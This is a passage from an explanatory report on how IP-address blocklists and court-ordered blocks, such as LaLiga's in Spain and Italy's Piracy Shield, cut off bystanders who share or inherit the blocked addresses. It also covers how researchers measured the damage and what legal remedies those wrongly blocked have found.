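| Monday, 12:30 | The bakery rents a server and gets the address | The bakery, by looking the address up and asking for another |
| Monday, 13:00 | The bakery's order confirmations bounce | The bakery, through the list's removal page; the receiving mail server, by making an exception |
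| Thursday, 12:00 | The entry expires | The list operator, automatically |

The half-hour gap on Monday is realistic. Amazon's cloud waits only 30 minutes before it reuses an address, according to earlier work cited in *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2022). The three-day expiry is modeled on Spamhaus's CSS list.

If a blocklist keeps an entry for E hours after the last abuse and the provider waits q hours before reusing the address, the next customer can be blocked for up to E − q hours. For the bakery, that is 72 − 0.5 = 71.5 hours. On UCEPROTECT's first level, where entries last seven days, it would be 167.5 hours with the same wait.

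The provider could avoid this by holding every released address for a week, but that would leave many addresses idle. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) describes an experiment that ran more than 3 million servers in one Amazon region over 101 days. The servers received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool. At that rate of about 30,000 servers a day, a week's quarantine would idle some 208,000 addresses, or 8% of the pool, because of a single customer. Holding back only addresses that appear on a public list would idle far fewer. Providers routinely pay for services that clean up the reputation of their addresses, so they already have a reason to care.

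The experiment also showed that old connections to an address can last long after it passes to a new customer. The servers received over 5 million messages from other cloud services, many with sensitive data such as financial transactions, and 5,446 domains had settings that the new holder of an address could exploit. An investigator who looks up an old domain may therefore find the address of a customer who has nothing to do with that domain.

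A provider can also limit how many addresses one abuser spoils. The big cloud companies choose the next address more or less at random. Pauley and colleagues model an attacker who holds 60 addresses at a time for ten minutes each, or 8,640 a day. A provider can instead give customers their own old addresses back first, so that an abuser keeps spoiling the same few. An attacker with many accounts can defeat this, so Pauley and colleagues propose also tracking how long each customer usually keeps an address, and giving customers with a quick turnover addresses that others held only briefly.

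In their tests, the method reduced the attacker's success by 83.8% compared with current practice. Success meant collecting new addresses and finding settings left by earlier customers, so the figure does not measure how much less mail would bounce. The method would also tend to give the most heavily abused addresses to honest customers who rent servers for short jobs.

### Buying or leasing a bad history

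Registries have almost no new IPv4 addresses left, so companies that need more buy or lease them from other holders. *WHEREIS* (2026) cites an estimate that 4.1% of all IPv4 address space is leased.

*A first look at the misuse and abuse of the IPv4 Transfer Market* (Giotsas, Livadariu and Gigis, 2020) compared 30,335 transfers between October 2009 and August 2019 with archives of blocklist records. Of the transferred ranges that networks were announcing, 40% had contained a listed address at some point, against 6% of other ranges. Because one listed address is enough to give a large range a record, the paper also split the ranges into /24s. Only 6% of the transferred /24s had contained a listed address, against 1% of the others, so the ratio stayed about the same.

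Transferred addresses made up 16% of all address space. Giotsas and colleagues excluded the largest networks, such as cloud companies and big internet providers, and found that transferred addresses accounted for 25% to 43% of the remaining blocklisted addresses in five categories of abuse, including phishing and malware. For spam, which matters most to a buyer who wants to send mail, the share was only 12%. They report that transferred addresses were 61% of all blocklisted addresses before this filtering. That is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the share for malware, by far the largest category, was 36%.

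Most blocklist entries came after the transfer, even for addresses already in use before it, so buyers seem to cause more of the abuse than they inherit. Some may trade addresses to get rid of a bad record. Of all networks, 15% took part in transfers, compared with 47% of those known for hijacking routes or hosting criminals, and about a third of these both bought and sold. The density of listed addresses in their ranges dropped at the transfer and rose again soon afterwards.

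If blocklist operators clear a range whenever it changes hands, abusers can escape a listing by trading addresses, but if they never clear it, honest buyers stay blocked for what the seller did. Outsiders also have trouble telling when a range actually changed hands. For 65% of the transferred ranges, the reported transfer date did not match any change in the network announcing the range.

A careful buyer can look up the range on public blocklists and make payment conditional on the seller getting it removed, but this doesn't cover private lists. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) reports that 70% of 65 surveyed network operators typically used a blocklist they had compiled themselves. A buyer usually cannot search such lists and may discover an entry only when a customer complains.

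Each new customer that leases a blocklisted range inherits the listing. If the owner of Stellar Group's leased /24 later leased it to an honest company without getting it off Spamhaus's DROP list, that company would be unreachable from every network that uses DROP.

### Sharing an address with an abuser

Behind a carrier NAT, the abuser and the bystanders use the address at the same time, so the provider can't clear its record between users. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who had to solve CAPTCHAs on every site hosted by Cloudflare because someone else behind the same address was sending spam. Cloudflare recommended resetting the device or asking the internet provider for another address, which is little help if the provider's other addresses are shared too.

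To find out how common this is, Ramanathan and colleagues collected 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020 and sent messages to BitTorrent file-sharing programs at the listed addresses. When programs with different identifiers answered from different ports of one address, at least two users were sharing it. The researchers found 29,700 shared addresses among the 2.2 million listed, and about 60% of the lists contained at least one.

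The study's main finding is that a listing can affect as many as 78 users for as many as 44 days. The two figures are separate maximums and do not describe a single address. The longer observation period was itself only 44 days, so some listings probably lasted longer. The method detected only two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, and those two might live in the same house. But it missed everyone who was not using BitTorrent at the time, so the number of people behind the busier addresses was probably much higher.

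The study also found 22,700 listed addresses in ranges where customers get a new address about once a day. These stayed on a list for three days on average, compared with nine for all listed addresses. If the abuser got a new address after the first day, other customers had the listed one for the remaining two.

In the same survey of 65 network operators, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about address reuse, 56% thought carrier NAT made blocklists less accurate, and 76% thought dynamic addresses did.

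### How much traffic comes from heavily shared addresses

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, found a way to recognise such addresses without seeing what anyone does online. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls in a smooth daily wave. They took hourly request counts from a large CDN for three weekdays in July 2025 and used a Fourier transform, which breaks a series into regular waves. An address counted as massively shared if its strongest wave had a period of 24 hours and if its three strongest waves together matched the real traffic closely enough. They measured the match as

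R² = 1 − Σ (h_t − f_t)² / Σ (h_t − h̄)²,

where h_t is the number of requests in hour t, f_t is the value that the three waves predict, and h̄ is the average. A perfect match scores 1, and the threshold was 0.7. To see what this meant in people, they added up the traffic of addresses that each served one subscriber. The total passed the test once it included between 45 and 160 of them, depending on the network.

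The method flagged only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses as massively shared, but they sent 41.1% of all IPv4 requests. The true number of massively shared addresses is uncertain, because the method also flagged up to 1–2% of addresses in two ranges where each should have had one subscriber, which is about the same as the worldwide rate. Some of those may really have been shared, for example by an office. The traffic figure is more reliable, because a wrongly flagged household adds very little traffic.

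The share of traffic grew from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. Roughly an eighth of this traffic comes from cloud networks rather than internet providers' customers, mostly through VPNs and company gateways, whose users at least chose the service or have an employer who did.

### Who bears most of the cost

Early internet users in North America and Europe received most of the IPv4 addresses, so providers elsewhere have to put more customers behind each one. Massively shared addresses carried 54% of internet providers' IPv4 traffic in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, but 29% in North America and 23% in Europe.

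Some countries depend almost completely on shared addresses. In Somalia they made up 62% of all active addresses and sent 97% of the traffic, so a user who gets a new address will probably get another shared one. Their share of traffic was also 97% in Guatemala. It was 92% in Ethiopia and 83% in Nigeria, where nearly all of this traffic came from mobile networks and many people have no fixed line to fall back on.

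For *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier on more than 200,000 addresses known to belong to carrier NATs, 180,000 used by VPNs and proxies, and almost 900,000 others, then applied it to Cloudflare's traffic. Websites that use Cloudflare rate-limited carrier NAT addresses three times as often as others, even though an average of 7% of requests from those addresses looked automated, compared with 13.1% from the rest.

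A rate limit blocks requests from an address that has sent too many in a given time. If a site allows 100 requests a minute, a household will rarely reach the limit, but 300 people sharing an address will exceed it through ordinary use if each makes one request every two minutes. Since the comparison counts addresses, the gap in the number of people affected must be much wider than three to one. The data come from Cloudflare's own systems, and the post gives no information on how long the limits lasted or how they affected users.

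African users are probably affected most. Giotsas and Fayed found a wider variety of browsers and apps behind each shared address there than on any other continent, so each limit or block is likely to affect more people. A website's owner may never notice the problem, especially if most of the site's customers live elsewhere.

### Letting the record expire or giving it less weight

Short expiry times work well for addresses that pass from one user to the next. A persistent abuser stays listed because each new detection restarts the expiry period. For the same reason, expiry does little for a carrier NAT address shared by thousands of customers. One infected computer may be cleaned up just as another starts sending spam, so the address never goes long enough without a detection to come off the list.

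It is usually better to treat the listing of a shared address as a weaker warning. Ramanathan and colleagues suggest greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily rejects a message and accepts it if the sender tries again. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, so their mail is only delayed, while many spam programs do not retry. The researchers still recommend blocking every listed address, shared or not, during a flood of hostile traffic, because the target may otherwise go offline for everyone.

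Website owners can make such allowances only if they know which addresses are shared. Cloudflare announced in 2021 that it was adding this information to its products, but its later study still found the threefold difference in rate limiting. Detecting shared addresses evidently does not help much until website owners change their rules.

Internet providers can now say themselves how many customers share an address. *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, Bush and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard file format for publishing this. The line "192.0.2.0/24,24,4000" means that 4,000 customers share those 256 addresses, or about 16 per address. A website could then allow each address about 16 times as many requests as it allows an address with one customer.

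A network could try to escape blocking by falsely claiming to use carrier NAT, so a website should not simply trust the number. The standard's optional digital signature proves only that the address holder published the file, not that its contents are true. As of November 2025, only RIPE NCC's database had a dedicated field for linking to these files. That database does not cover the regions with the most sharing, although providers there can put the link in a general comments field. Hsu and colleagues are not certain that the standard will be widely adopted.

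Massively shared addresses send only 5.6% of IPv6 traffic, so IPv6 could remove most of the problem, but only when both the user's provider and the site support it. About half of the massively shared IPv4 traffic comes from networks where customers also have IPv6. In Africa the figure is below 20%, and Hsu and colleagues found no sign that affected customers had working IPv6 at 79% of the leading providers they examined there.

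Websites can also overblock in IPv6. Devices often change their IPv6 address, so blocking a single address achieves little and a website has to block a range. If the provider gives each customer a /64 and the website blocks a /48, it cuts off as many as 2^(64−48) = 65,536 customers. The new file format can help here too, because it lets the provider publish the size of each customer's range. A few large mobile providers, including one in the United States and one in Indonesia, appear to put several customers in the same /64, so even blocking a single /64 would affect bystanders.

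## Measuring the damage after a block

Outsiders can confirm a block without help from whoever ordered it. Volunteers inside the country try to connect to many addresses while a machine abroad tries the same ones. An address that nearly always fails inside the country and nearly always works outside it is probably blocked, and DNS records then show which domains used it. OONI did this for the football blocks in Spain. For Italy's Piracy Shield, researchers at the University of Twente worked from a leaked copy of the blocklist, so they did not need to find the blocked addresses by testing.

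### Finding the blocked addresses in Spain

Volunteers run OONI's app, which tries to open websites from a standard list and records whether each connection succeeds. OONI took the results from Spain between 1 January and 1 June 2026, grouped them by address, provider and hour, and compared them with tests from a control point in Frankfurt. It counted an address as blocked on a provider's network during a given hour if two conditions held:

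- The control point had tested the address more than five times, and fewer than 1% of those tests had failed.
- Volunteers on the provider's network had tested it at least twice in that hour, and more than 90% of those tests had failed.

The first condition excludes servers that are down. The second requires more than 90% of tests to fail, so if there are ten or fewer, all of them must fail. But two tests are enough to meet it, and both could fail by chance. OONI therefore relied on the same failures recurring during matches and across several providers.

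OONI's second signal was Digi's substitute certificate, which a genuine website would never present. Seeing it once proves that someone intercepted the connection.

To check the timing, OONI followed one address that volunteers had tested throughout the season. It scored each period as log((f + 0.5) / (s + 0.5)), where f is the number of failed tests and s the number of successful ones. With natural logarithms, ten failures and no successes score about 3.0, the reverse scores about −3.0, and one failure with no successes scores about 1.1. Adding 0.5 avoids dividing by zero and keeps the score close to zero when there are few tests. On seven networks, the block began just before matches and ended soon after them. Ordinary faults do not follow match times, so this is strong evidence that the football blocks caused the failures.

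### From addresses to domains

OONI then matched the blocked addresses with its lookups of 9.2 million domains and found 554,507 domains that had been blocked at some time. It reports this as 5.8% of the list, but 554,507 is 6.0% of 9.2 million, so the count is safer to quote than the percentage.

A domain that one provider blocked for an hour counts as much in this total as a domain that every provider blocked each weekend. The hourly figures measure severity better. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses cut off more than 400,000 domains at once. On Telefónica's network this happened in 144 separate hours, with a peak of 478,052 domains.

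TechRadar's *Over 500,000 websites wrongly blocked in Spain* calls all 554,507 domains on OONI's list legitimate. The list also includes the pirate sites LaLiga was targeting, although they are probably a tiny part of it.

The number of domains per blocked address varied enormously between companies:

| Company (main network) | Affected domains | Blocked addresses | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
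| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare | 501,305 | 2,218 | 226 |
| Amazon | 11,647 | 4,286 | 2.7 |

Squarespace and Cloudflare put many customers behind each shared address, while Amazon mostly rents out machines that each have their own address. Amazon had almost twice as many blocked addresses as Cloudflare but only about a fortieth of the affected domains.

Cloudflare's average of 226 is misleading. If 20 addresses cut off 400,000 domains, each accounts for 20,000 on average.

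One of OONI's two signals, the substitute certificates on Digi's network, accounts for 7,334 of the 7,441 blocked addresses but only 10,759 of the domains. The other 540,000 or so domains therefore seem to have depended on just over a hundred addresses. If so, LaLiga could have avoided nearly all the damage OONI counted by leaving those addresses off its list.

### How far to trust the Spanish figures

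OONI could test only the addresses used by websites on its test lists. LaLiga reports about 3,000 blocked addresses, and an independent test inside Digi's network found nearly 800 during one match, according to Coinerella. OONI saw 4 to 20 in a typical match hour, at most a few per cent of either number. Volunteers can improve the coverage by choosing what to test. OONI's *Bloqueos LaLiga* (2025), a shared test list created by a volunteer, contains domains hit by earlier blocks, services popular in Spain and pages connected with the league. Such a list finds more blocks, but the share of its sites that fail is a poor guide to the web as a whole.

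Most of these gaps make OONI's total too low, but one could make it either too high or too low. The DNS lookups began only on 4 May, so OONI used its earliest scan for the first four months. It would wrongly count a site as blocked in January if the site moved to a blocked address in April, and it would miss a site that moved away from one.

The method also finds Cloudflare's addresses more easily than others because many of the tested websites share them, making them more likely to get the two tests an hour that the rule requires. Cloudflare's 90% share of the affected domains may therefore be somewhat too high.

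Cloudflare also paid for part of the study, and LaLiga regards the company as an opponent. AP's *Spanish soccer league battles Cloudflare over piracy* reports that the league told US trade officials Cloudflare was the main facilitator of unauthorised broadcasts of its matches. OONI says it worked independently. More importantly, it has published its data, including the full lists of affected addresses and domains, so anyone can check the result.

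LaLiga has questioned OONI's methodology. More than a year before the study, it had described the disruption as the result of blocking "a few IP addresses". That is consistent with OONI's findings, since blocking a few addresses was enough to cause the disruption. LaLiga and Movistar must give providers an up-to-date list of the addresses and domains to block, according to a written government answer published by the Congreso de los Diputados. LaLiga and Movistar could settle most of the argument by releasing the old lists at the end of each season, so that anyone could count the affected sites without relying on volunteers or on Cloudflare's money.

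### A leaked list in Italy

AGCOM has refused requests to publish Piracy Shield's list. It runs a website where people can check one address or domain at a time, and an Italian provider, Infotech, runs another. Somebody was also posting what looked like the whole list on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a note claiming that the data were random. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues checked the entries against the two websites and found that they were real. The GitHub list contained 10,918 addresses, of which 10,766 were still blocked on 4 June 2025, over 99% of the number Infotech reported.

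The researchers compared these addresses with DNS records for 262 million domains and with 1.8 billion hostnames from certificate logs. They removed every hostname that Piracy Shield had ever blocked by name, on the assumption that it was a real target. This left 7,114 hostnames, 6,712 of them completely affected. Only 1,931 answered a web request, and the researchers sorted these by hand:

| Type of site | Number |
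|---|---|
| Unrelated to streaming | 510 |
| Streaming | 617 |
| Unclear, for example parked or closed to visitors | 804 |

More than half of the sites blocked in Italy that could be classified were streaming sites, so a raw count of hostnames would have badly overstated the number of bystanders. OONI did not sort Spain's domains this way, so the Italian figure to compare with its 554,507 is the unsorted total of 7,114. Spain's total is still far higher, mainly because its blocks hit Cloudflare's shared addresses.

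Blocks on just 131 addresses, about 1.2% of the list, caused 508 of the 510 confirmed cases. The affected sites included those of a car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant, and 19 Albanian websites shared a single blocked address. Many of the others used large hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner, which may have passed addresses on to new customers without knowing they were blocked. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) shows that in 72 cases the block hit only the site's mail server, so the website still loaded in Italy but email from Italian customers could fail.

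The study's average blocking time of about 320 days appears to cover all the affected domains, not just the 510 legitimate sites. It may be too low, because the study covered only 16 months and many blocks were still in force when it ended. It may also be too high, because Infotech does not report when a block was lifted, so Sommese and colleagues had to leave lifted blocks out of the historical part of the study. They therefore missed short accidental blocks, such as the one that took Google Drive offline for several hours.

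The researchers made all their measurements from outside Italy to comply with its ban on accessing blocked content. Their figures therefore show what AGCOM ordered providers to block. OONI's tests show what happened on particular networks, but only for the addresses that volunteers happened to test.

#### Whether the pirates moved

Sommese and colleagues had DNS histories for 6,630 hostnames that Piracy Shield had blocked. After the block, 5,259 of them began using at least one new IPv4 address, and 4,039 had a new address that was not on the blocklist. Piracy Shield does not block IPv6 addresses, and 1,568 of the hostnames gained one after the block. Italian viewers could still reach these sites if they used a public resolver that ignored the blocklist.

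This suggests that pirates moved to avoid the blocks but does not prove it, because websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons and the study has no comparison group of similar, unblocked sites. It did not measure how many people in Italy were still watching, so it cannot show how much piracy the blocks prevented.

There is better evidence that many entries no longer served their purpose. Only 51% of the blocked addresses still responded to a scan. IPXO, a marketplace for leased addresses, helped the researchers trace 1,012 blocked addresses that its customers had leased, and 250 of these had since gone to different companies.

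### Germany's blocking orders, 2002

Researchers compared filtered and unfiltered answers long before these studies. In February 2002, the district government of Düsseldorf ordered 78 internet providers to block two neo-Nazi websites hosted in the United States. Most of the providers that complied changed the answers their DNS resolvers gave. For *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, Dornseif (2003) queried the resolvers of providers in the region over four days in May 2003. He compared their replies with those of a resolver he knew to be unaltered and found that 27 providers had tampered with theirs.

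All 27 providers broke some email, although the blocking order mentioned only web pages. One of a domain's DNS records specifies where mail servers should deliver its email. The usual DNS software could not replace just one record, so a provider that inserted a false web address also had to supply all the domain's other records. Only one provider tried to keep the mail record correct, and its copy was out of date. Two others directed the banned site's incoming email to their own machines.

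The blocks also covered both too much and too little. At 15 of the 27 providers, customers lost access to a related site that the order did not name and that different people ran. Twelve providers blocked a banned site's address when it began with "www" but not when the "www" was left out. This is called underblocking, and *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* treats it as the counterpart of overblocking.

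Whether a provider had complied depended on how one read the order, which used "page", "site" and "home page" almost interchangeably. Dornseif tried six readings and found that no provider had complied if the order meant blocking web access and leaving other services alone, but 15 had if it meant blocking all communication with everything under the domain. Anyone who measures overblocking first has to settle what the order required, which is much easier when the order is clearly written.

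Dornseif queried the resolvers from outside the providers' networks, so some customers may have received different answers. He also warned that his sample was not representative, so 27 out of 27 does not show that every provider in the region broke email. He called for methods to estimate side effects before a government orders a block.

### What domain counts leave out

#### Visits and money

A CDN could estimate how many visits a block prevented by comparing its traffic from Spanish networks during matches with traffic at the same hours on weekends without football. Blocked visits never reach the CDN, but they would show up as a drop in traffic. Cloudflare is well placed to publish this comparison for its own customers, ideally with enough data for others to check it.

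Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the blocks cost bystanders as a whole in Spain or Italy. The evidence consists of individual cases, such as the consultant in Pego. A shop can make a rough estimate of its own loss:

L = h × r × b × (1 − p)

Here h is the number of hours blocked, r the shop's usual profit per hour, b the share of its customers whose providers apply the block, and p the share of missed orders that customers place later. With invented values of four hours, €50, 80% and 50%, the shop loses €80 in a weekend. Multiplying a loss like this by 554,507 would be meaningless, because many of the domains sell nothing and others have hardly any customers in Spain.

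Estimates of the league's losses are not much more reliable. Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, repeats LaLiga's figure of up to €700 million a year, which is more than three times the LaLiga estimate of about €200 million that Sommese and colleagues cite. Neither source explains how the league arrived at its number. LaLiga also claims that blocking cut piracy by 40 to 60%. TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* considers such results possible, at least in short bursts, but notes that even a 40% cut would be unprecedented.

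#### Safety

Some harm appears only in an emergency, so a count taken on a normal day would not include it. One of the Italian sites belonged to a telehealth programme that depended on two name servers, and Piracy Shield had blocked one of them. The site still worked, but a fault or an attack on the other server would have taken it offline. The list also contained 15 addresses of companies that protect websites from floods of hostile traffic. A site that moved to one of these addresses during an attack would have become unreachable from Italy.

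#### People who never find out

According to Prado in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, site owners often learn that Piracy Shield has blocked their sites only when users complain or email from Italy fails.

One example is a small Portuguese hosting company that rented an IP address from Hetzner. Piracy Shield had blocked the address in February 2024, and for 16 days in May the block disrupted 325 of the hostnames that depended on it. The company noticed that it had lost email contact with Italian customers but did not know that Piracy Shield was the cause. It asked Hetzner for a different address, which solved the problem. The old address was still on the blocklist in June 2025, by which time Hetzner could have given it to another customer.

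## Liability and redress for those wrongly cut off

A business that discovers a block has cut off its customers or email can complain to whoever asked for the block, ask the court to withdraw its order, sue for damages, or go to a constitutional or human rights court. Website owners have won cases against Turkey and Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, but only after years. In Spain, complaints, a request to the original court and a constitutional appeal have all failed to stop the football blocks.

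### Complaining to whoever asked for the block

A complaint costs little, and in theory the site's owner only has to show that the site is lawful and was unreachable. Carles Enric, whose site the Spanish blocks had cut off, complained in February 2026. According to Insider Sport (2026), LaLiga replied that his site's address was infringing its rights and suggested that he contact Cloudflare. Enric then asked Vodafone, one of the providers, and published its answer on X. Vodafone wrote that there was "no effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism" to prevent collateral damage or to tell users the real reason for a block. It added that the judgment authorised the blocks until 2027 without requiring any such mechanism.

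LaLiga says its teams have tools for assessing impact, including real-time traffic analysis, but these did not protect Enric's site. The league may use them voluntarily, so its statement doesn't contradict Vodafone.

People can also send technical evidence to LaLiga's mailbox and ask for a review, but the league said in May 2025 that nobody had made a formal complaint there. In an October statement, *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation* (2025), LaLiga said it had received no "legal complaints" about IP blocking. Yet in March it had announced the defeat of two court challenges, from Cloudflare and from RootedCON, an association that runs a security conference in Madrid. The October statement can be true only if "legal complaints" excludes challenges to the court order itself. LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, has also referred to a handful of complaints that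 he considers genuine.

Some site owners have reason to keep quiet. TorrentFreak's *LaLiga Threatens Cloudflare Customer For Using an IP Address Linked to Piracy* describes a message that the league reportedly sent to a blogger who had nothing to do with piracy. In it, the league told him to require Cloudflare to prevent piracy at his shared address, although customers have very little power over what Cloudflare does. The league also warned that people who cooperate with criminals, even by doing nothing, face criminal and civil action.

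The Spanish government has mostly told people harmed by overblocking to go to court. In October 2025 the Culture Ministry had no formal complaints about overblocking and no figures for the damage, according to *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2025), a written answer to parliament. The ministry encouraged anyone affected to take legal action. In a later *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2026), the digital ministry acknowledged the side effects and said it was discussing them with associations, small businesses and individual users, but it announced no remedy.

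Anyone seeking redress needs evidence from the time of the block, because the site usually works again by Sunday night. According to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Over-Blocking Victims Turn to the Blockchain Hoping to Make LaLiga Pay*, a volunteer project called the Immutable Domain Monitor tests members' domains and stores time-stamped logs on public blockchains, so that nobody can alter them later. A time stamp proves that a record existed at a certain moment, but not that the test was sound. The developers are also anonymous, so a court might have nobody to question. Matching tests from OONI or confirmation from Cloudflare would make the logs much harder to dismiss.

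### Asking the court to withdraw its order

No bystander took part in the Barcelona case that led to the judgment of December 2024. An earlier *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2025), from June, lists the defendants as six companies belonging to Vodafone, Orange, Digi and Telefónica. They did not dispute the need for the order, and nobody in court had a reason to argue that it would harm bystanders. The court granted it partly because it did not consider the measures "harmful to third parties", according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*.

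Cloudflare, RootedCON and others asked the same court to annul the judgment after shared IP addresses were first blocked. It refused on 25 March 2025, and they could not appeal. According to the decision, as quoted in LaLiga's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025), the applicants had not proved any damage, "nor is such damage identified, nor quantified", and had not asked the court to take evidence of any.

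The government's June answer gives a different impression, because it mentions several reports that Cloudflare and RootedCON had filed on the harm. Both accounts can be right if the reports showed that lawful sites had gone offline but did not name the owners or put a figure on their losses. A court can reasonably demand such figures before it awards compensation. It makes less sense to demand them to decide whether an order harms third parties at all, since a shop that customers cannot reach has suffered some harm even if nobody knows how much. In its February statement, LaLiga itself had acknowledged disruptions.

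Applicants could now meet part of the court's standard using the domains that OONI has since identified. Quantifying the loss is harder. A shop that loses €80 of profit in each of the season's 38 rounds has about €3,000 to claim, and it could easily spend more than that on an expert.

A company with more at stake did get a Spanish judge to consider bystanders. In February 2026 a court ordered NordVPN and ProtonVPN to block 16 websites without hearing either company, according to ThaiCERT's *Spanish Court Orders NordVPN and ProtonVPN to Block LaLiga Piracy Websites* (2026). When NordVPN later faced fines for not complying, its experts told the court that the listed addresses changed within hours and that blocking them would cut off thousands of lawful sites. The judge found a genuine technical dispute and imposed no fine, according to the company's own account (NordVPN, 2026). The decision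 is preliminary and does not settle which side's experts were right. NordVPN was also a party to the case and could pay for experts, unlike most bystanders.

### Suing for damages

A claimant generally has to prove that the defendant acted wrongfully and caused a loss, and how large that loss was. A provider can answer that it obeyed a court order, and a blocklist operator that it only published an opinion.

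#### e360 v. Spamhaus

The best-known American lawsuit over a private blocklist ended with an award of three dollars to e360, an email marketing company that Spamhaus had listed as a spammer. The company was the intended target of the listing, but a bystander would have to prove its losses in the same way.

In 2006, e360 Insight sued Spamhaus in Illinois for defamation and for interference with its existing and future contracts. Spamhaus, based in Britain, objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it and then gave up its defence. Its lawyers withdrew in the middle of a hearing, according to CircleID. The judge then granted a default judgment, which a claimant can win without a trial when the other side does not defend itself. He awarded $11,715,000 on the basis of a sworn statement by e360's owner, David Linhardt. The trial court later explained in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus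 Project, The* that $9.25 million of this was for work Linhardt said e360 could have won from prospective customers.

Spamhaus changed its mind and appealed. In 2007 the appeals court upheld the default judgment but cancelled the damages, because Linhardt's statement alone could not support them, according to FindLaw's summary of *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007). With liability settled, e360 only had to give a reasonable estimate of its loss. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and e360 missed a court deadline for written answers. In its late answers, e360 named 16 new witnesses and raised its claim more than tenfold. The judge excluded the new witnesses and any damages above the original $11.7 million.

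| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Default judgment, 2006 | $11,715,000 awarded |
| Evidence exchanged before the trial | $135,173,577 claimed |
| Revised exhibit for the trial | $122,271,346 claimed |
| Closing argument | $30,000,000 claimed |
| Trial court, 2010 | $27,002 awarded |
| Appeals court, 2011 | $3 awarded |

Linhardt's companies had made a combined profit of $332,000 in five years, according to Pinsent Masons' *$11m Spamhaus damages award reduced to $27,000*. At that rate, the highest claim equalled about 2,000 years of profit. The trial judge accepted only that e360 had lost three customers because of the listing, who together paid it about $27,000 a month. He awarded one month of those payments plus $2 in nominal damages.

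In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit also cancelled the $27,000 award because it was based on revenue, not profit. Linhardt had admitted that e360 paid royalties when its emails earned money, and he had offered no evidence of what was left after such costs.

No court decided whether Spamhaus was right to list e360, because liability rested on the default judgment. Better bookkeeping would have solved much of e360's problem, but an honest claimant would still find it hard to count the lost messages. Spamhaus could not have supplied the number, because it blocked no email itself and gave its list away without recording who used it. A sender's best evidence is probably the error notices returned to its own mail server, so it should save them from the first day.

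#### The American protection for filtering

Spamhaus also had a viable defence under section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 but never got to use it, according to *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. Paragraph (A) protects a provider or user of an online service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material, and its text does not mention good faith. A mail provider that refuses messages would rely on (A), while Spamhaus, which supplies the list, would probably rely on (B).

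Congress wrote these rules because filtering had exposed companies to liability. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service that screened its users' posts, was responsible for whatever it missed. Four years earlier another court had found that CompuServe, which did not screen, was not responsible for its users' content.

The Ninth Circuit limited this protection in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), holding by two votes to one that the law does not protect blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus". Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag Enigma's two most popular programs as potentially unwanted. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes was trying to take its customers. The decision reversed a lower court, which had dismissed the case on the ground that Malwarebytes could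 block whatever it found objectionable.

That ruling only allowed the case to continue. In 2021 the lower court dismissed it again, this time for lack of merit, according to *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help* (2021), also on Goldman's blog. The Ninth Circuit revived part of it in 2023.

EFF argues that the 2019 ruling misreads the law and will discourage people from building filters. The concern is reasonable, because a claimant can now get past the immunity early in a case by alleging a bad motive, and a small blocklist may be unable to afford the years of litigation that follow. But without a limit on the immunity, a security company could disable its competitors' products and avoid liability by calling them objectionable.

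Few bystanders compete with the blocklist that lists them, so the Enigma exception would rarely help. They might have another argument, which neither case tested. The law covers material that the provider or user *considers* objectionable. Spamhaus extended A2B's listing to customers in another city to put pressure on A2B, without accusing those customers of sending spam. An American company in their position could argue that nobody had objected to its mail. Spamhaus could reply that it objects to all mail from a network that tolerates spammers, and a court might well accept that.

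#### Orders without notice, and the bond

American federal courts can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally limits the order to 14 days. It also requires the applicant to provide security, usually a bond, to compensate "any party" later found to have been wrongfully restrained.

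Bystanders seldom collect from a bond because they are not parties to the case. In Microsoft's case over the 23 domains, No-IP was a defendant but its customers were not. Even No-IP could have collected only if the court found the order wrongful, and it settled before the court could decide that. The bond usually also caps what an injured party can recover. A hypothetical $1 million bond would have provided about 20 cents for each of the nearly 5 million hostnames under those domains.

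EFF found two other faults with that order. Microsoft had played down the number of innocent users, even though lawyers who appear without an opponent must be especially candid with the court. The order also bound the domain registries, but Rule 65 lets such an order bind only the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them, and the registries were none of these. Either fault might have persuaded a judge to cancel the order, but cancelling it would not have compensated the customers.

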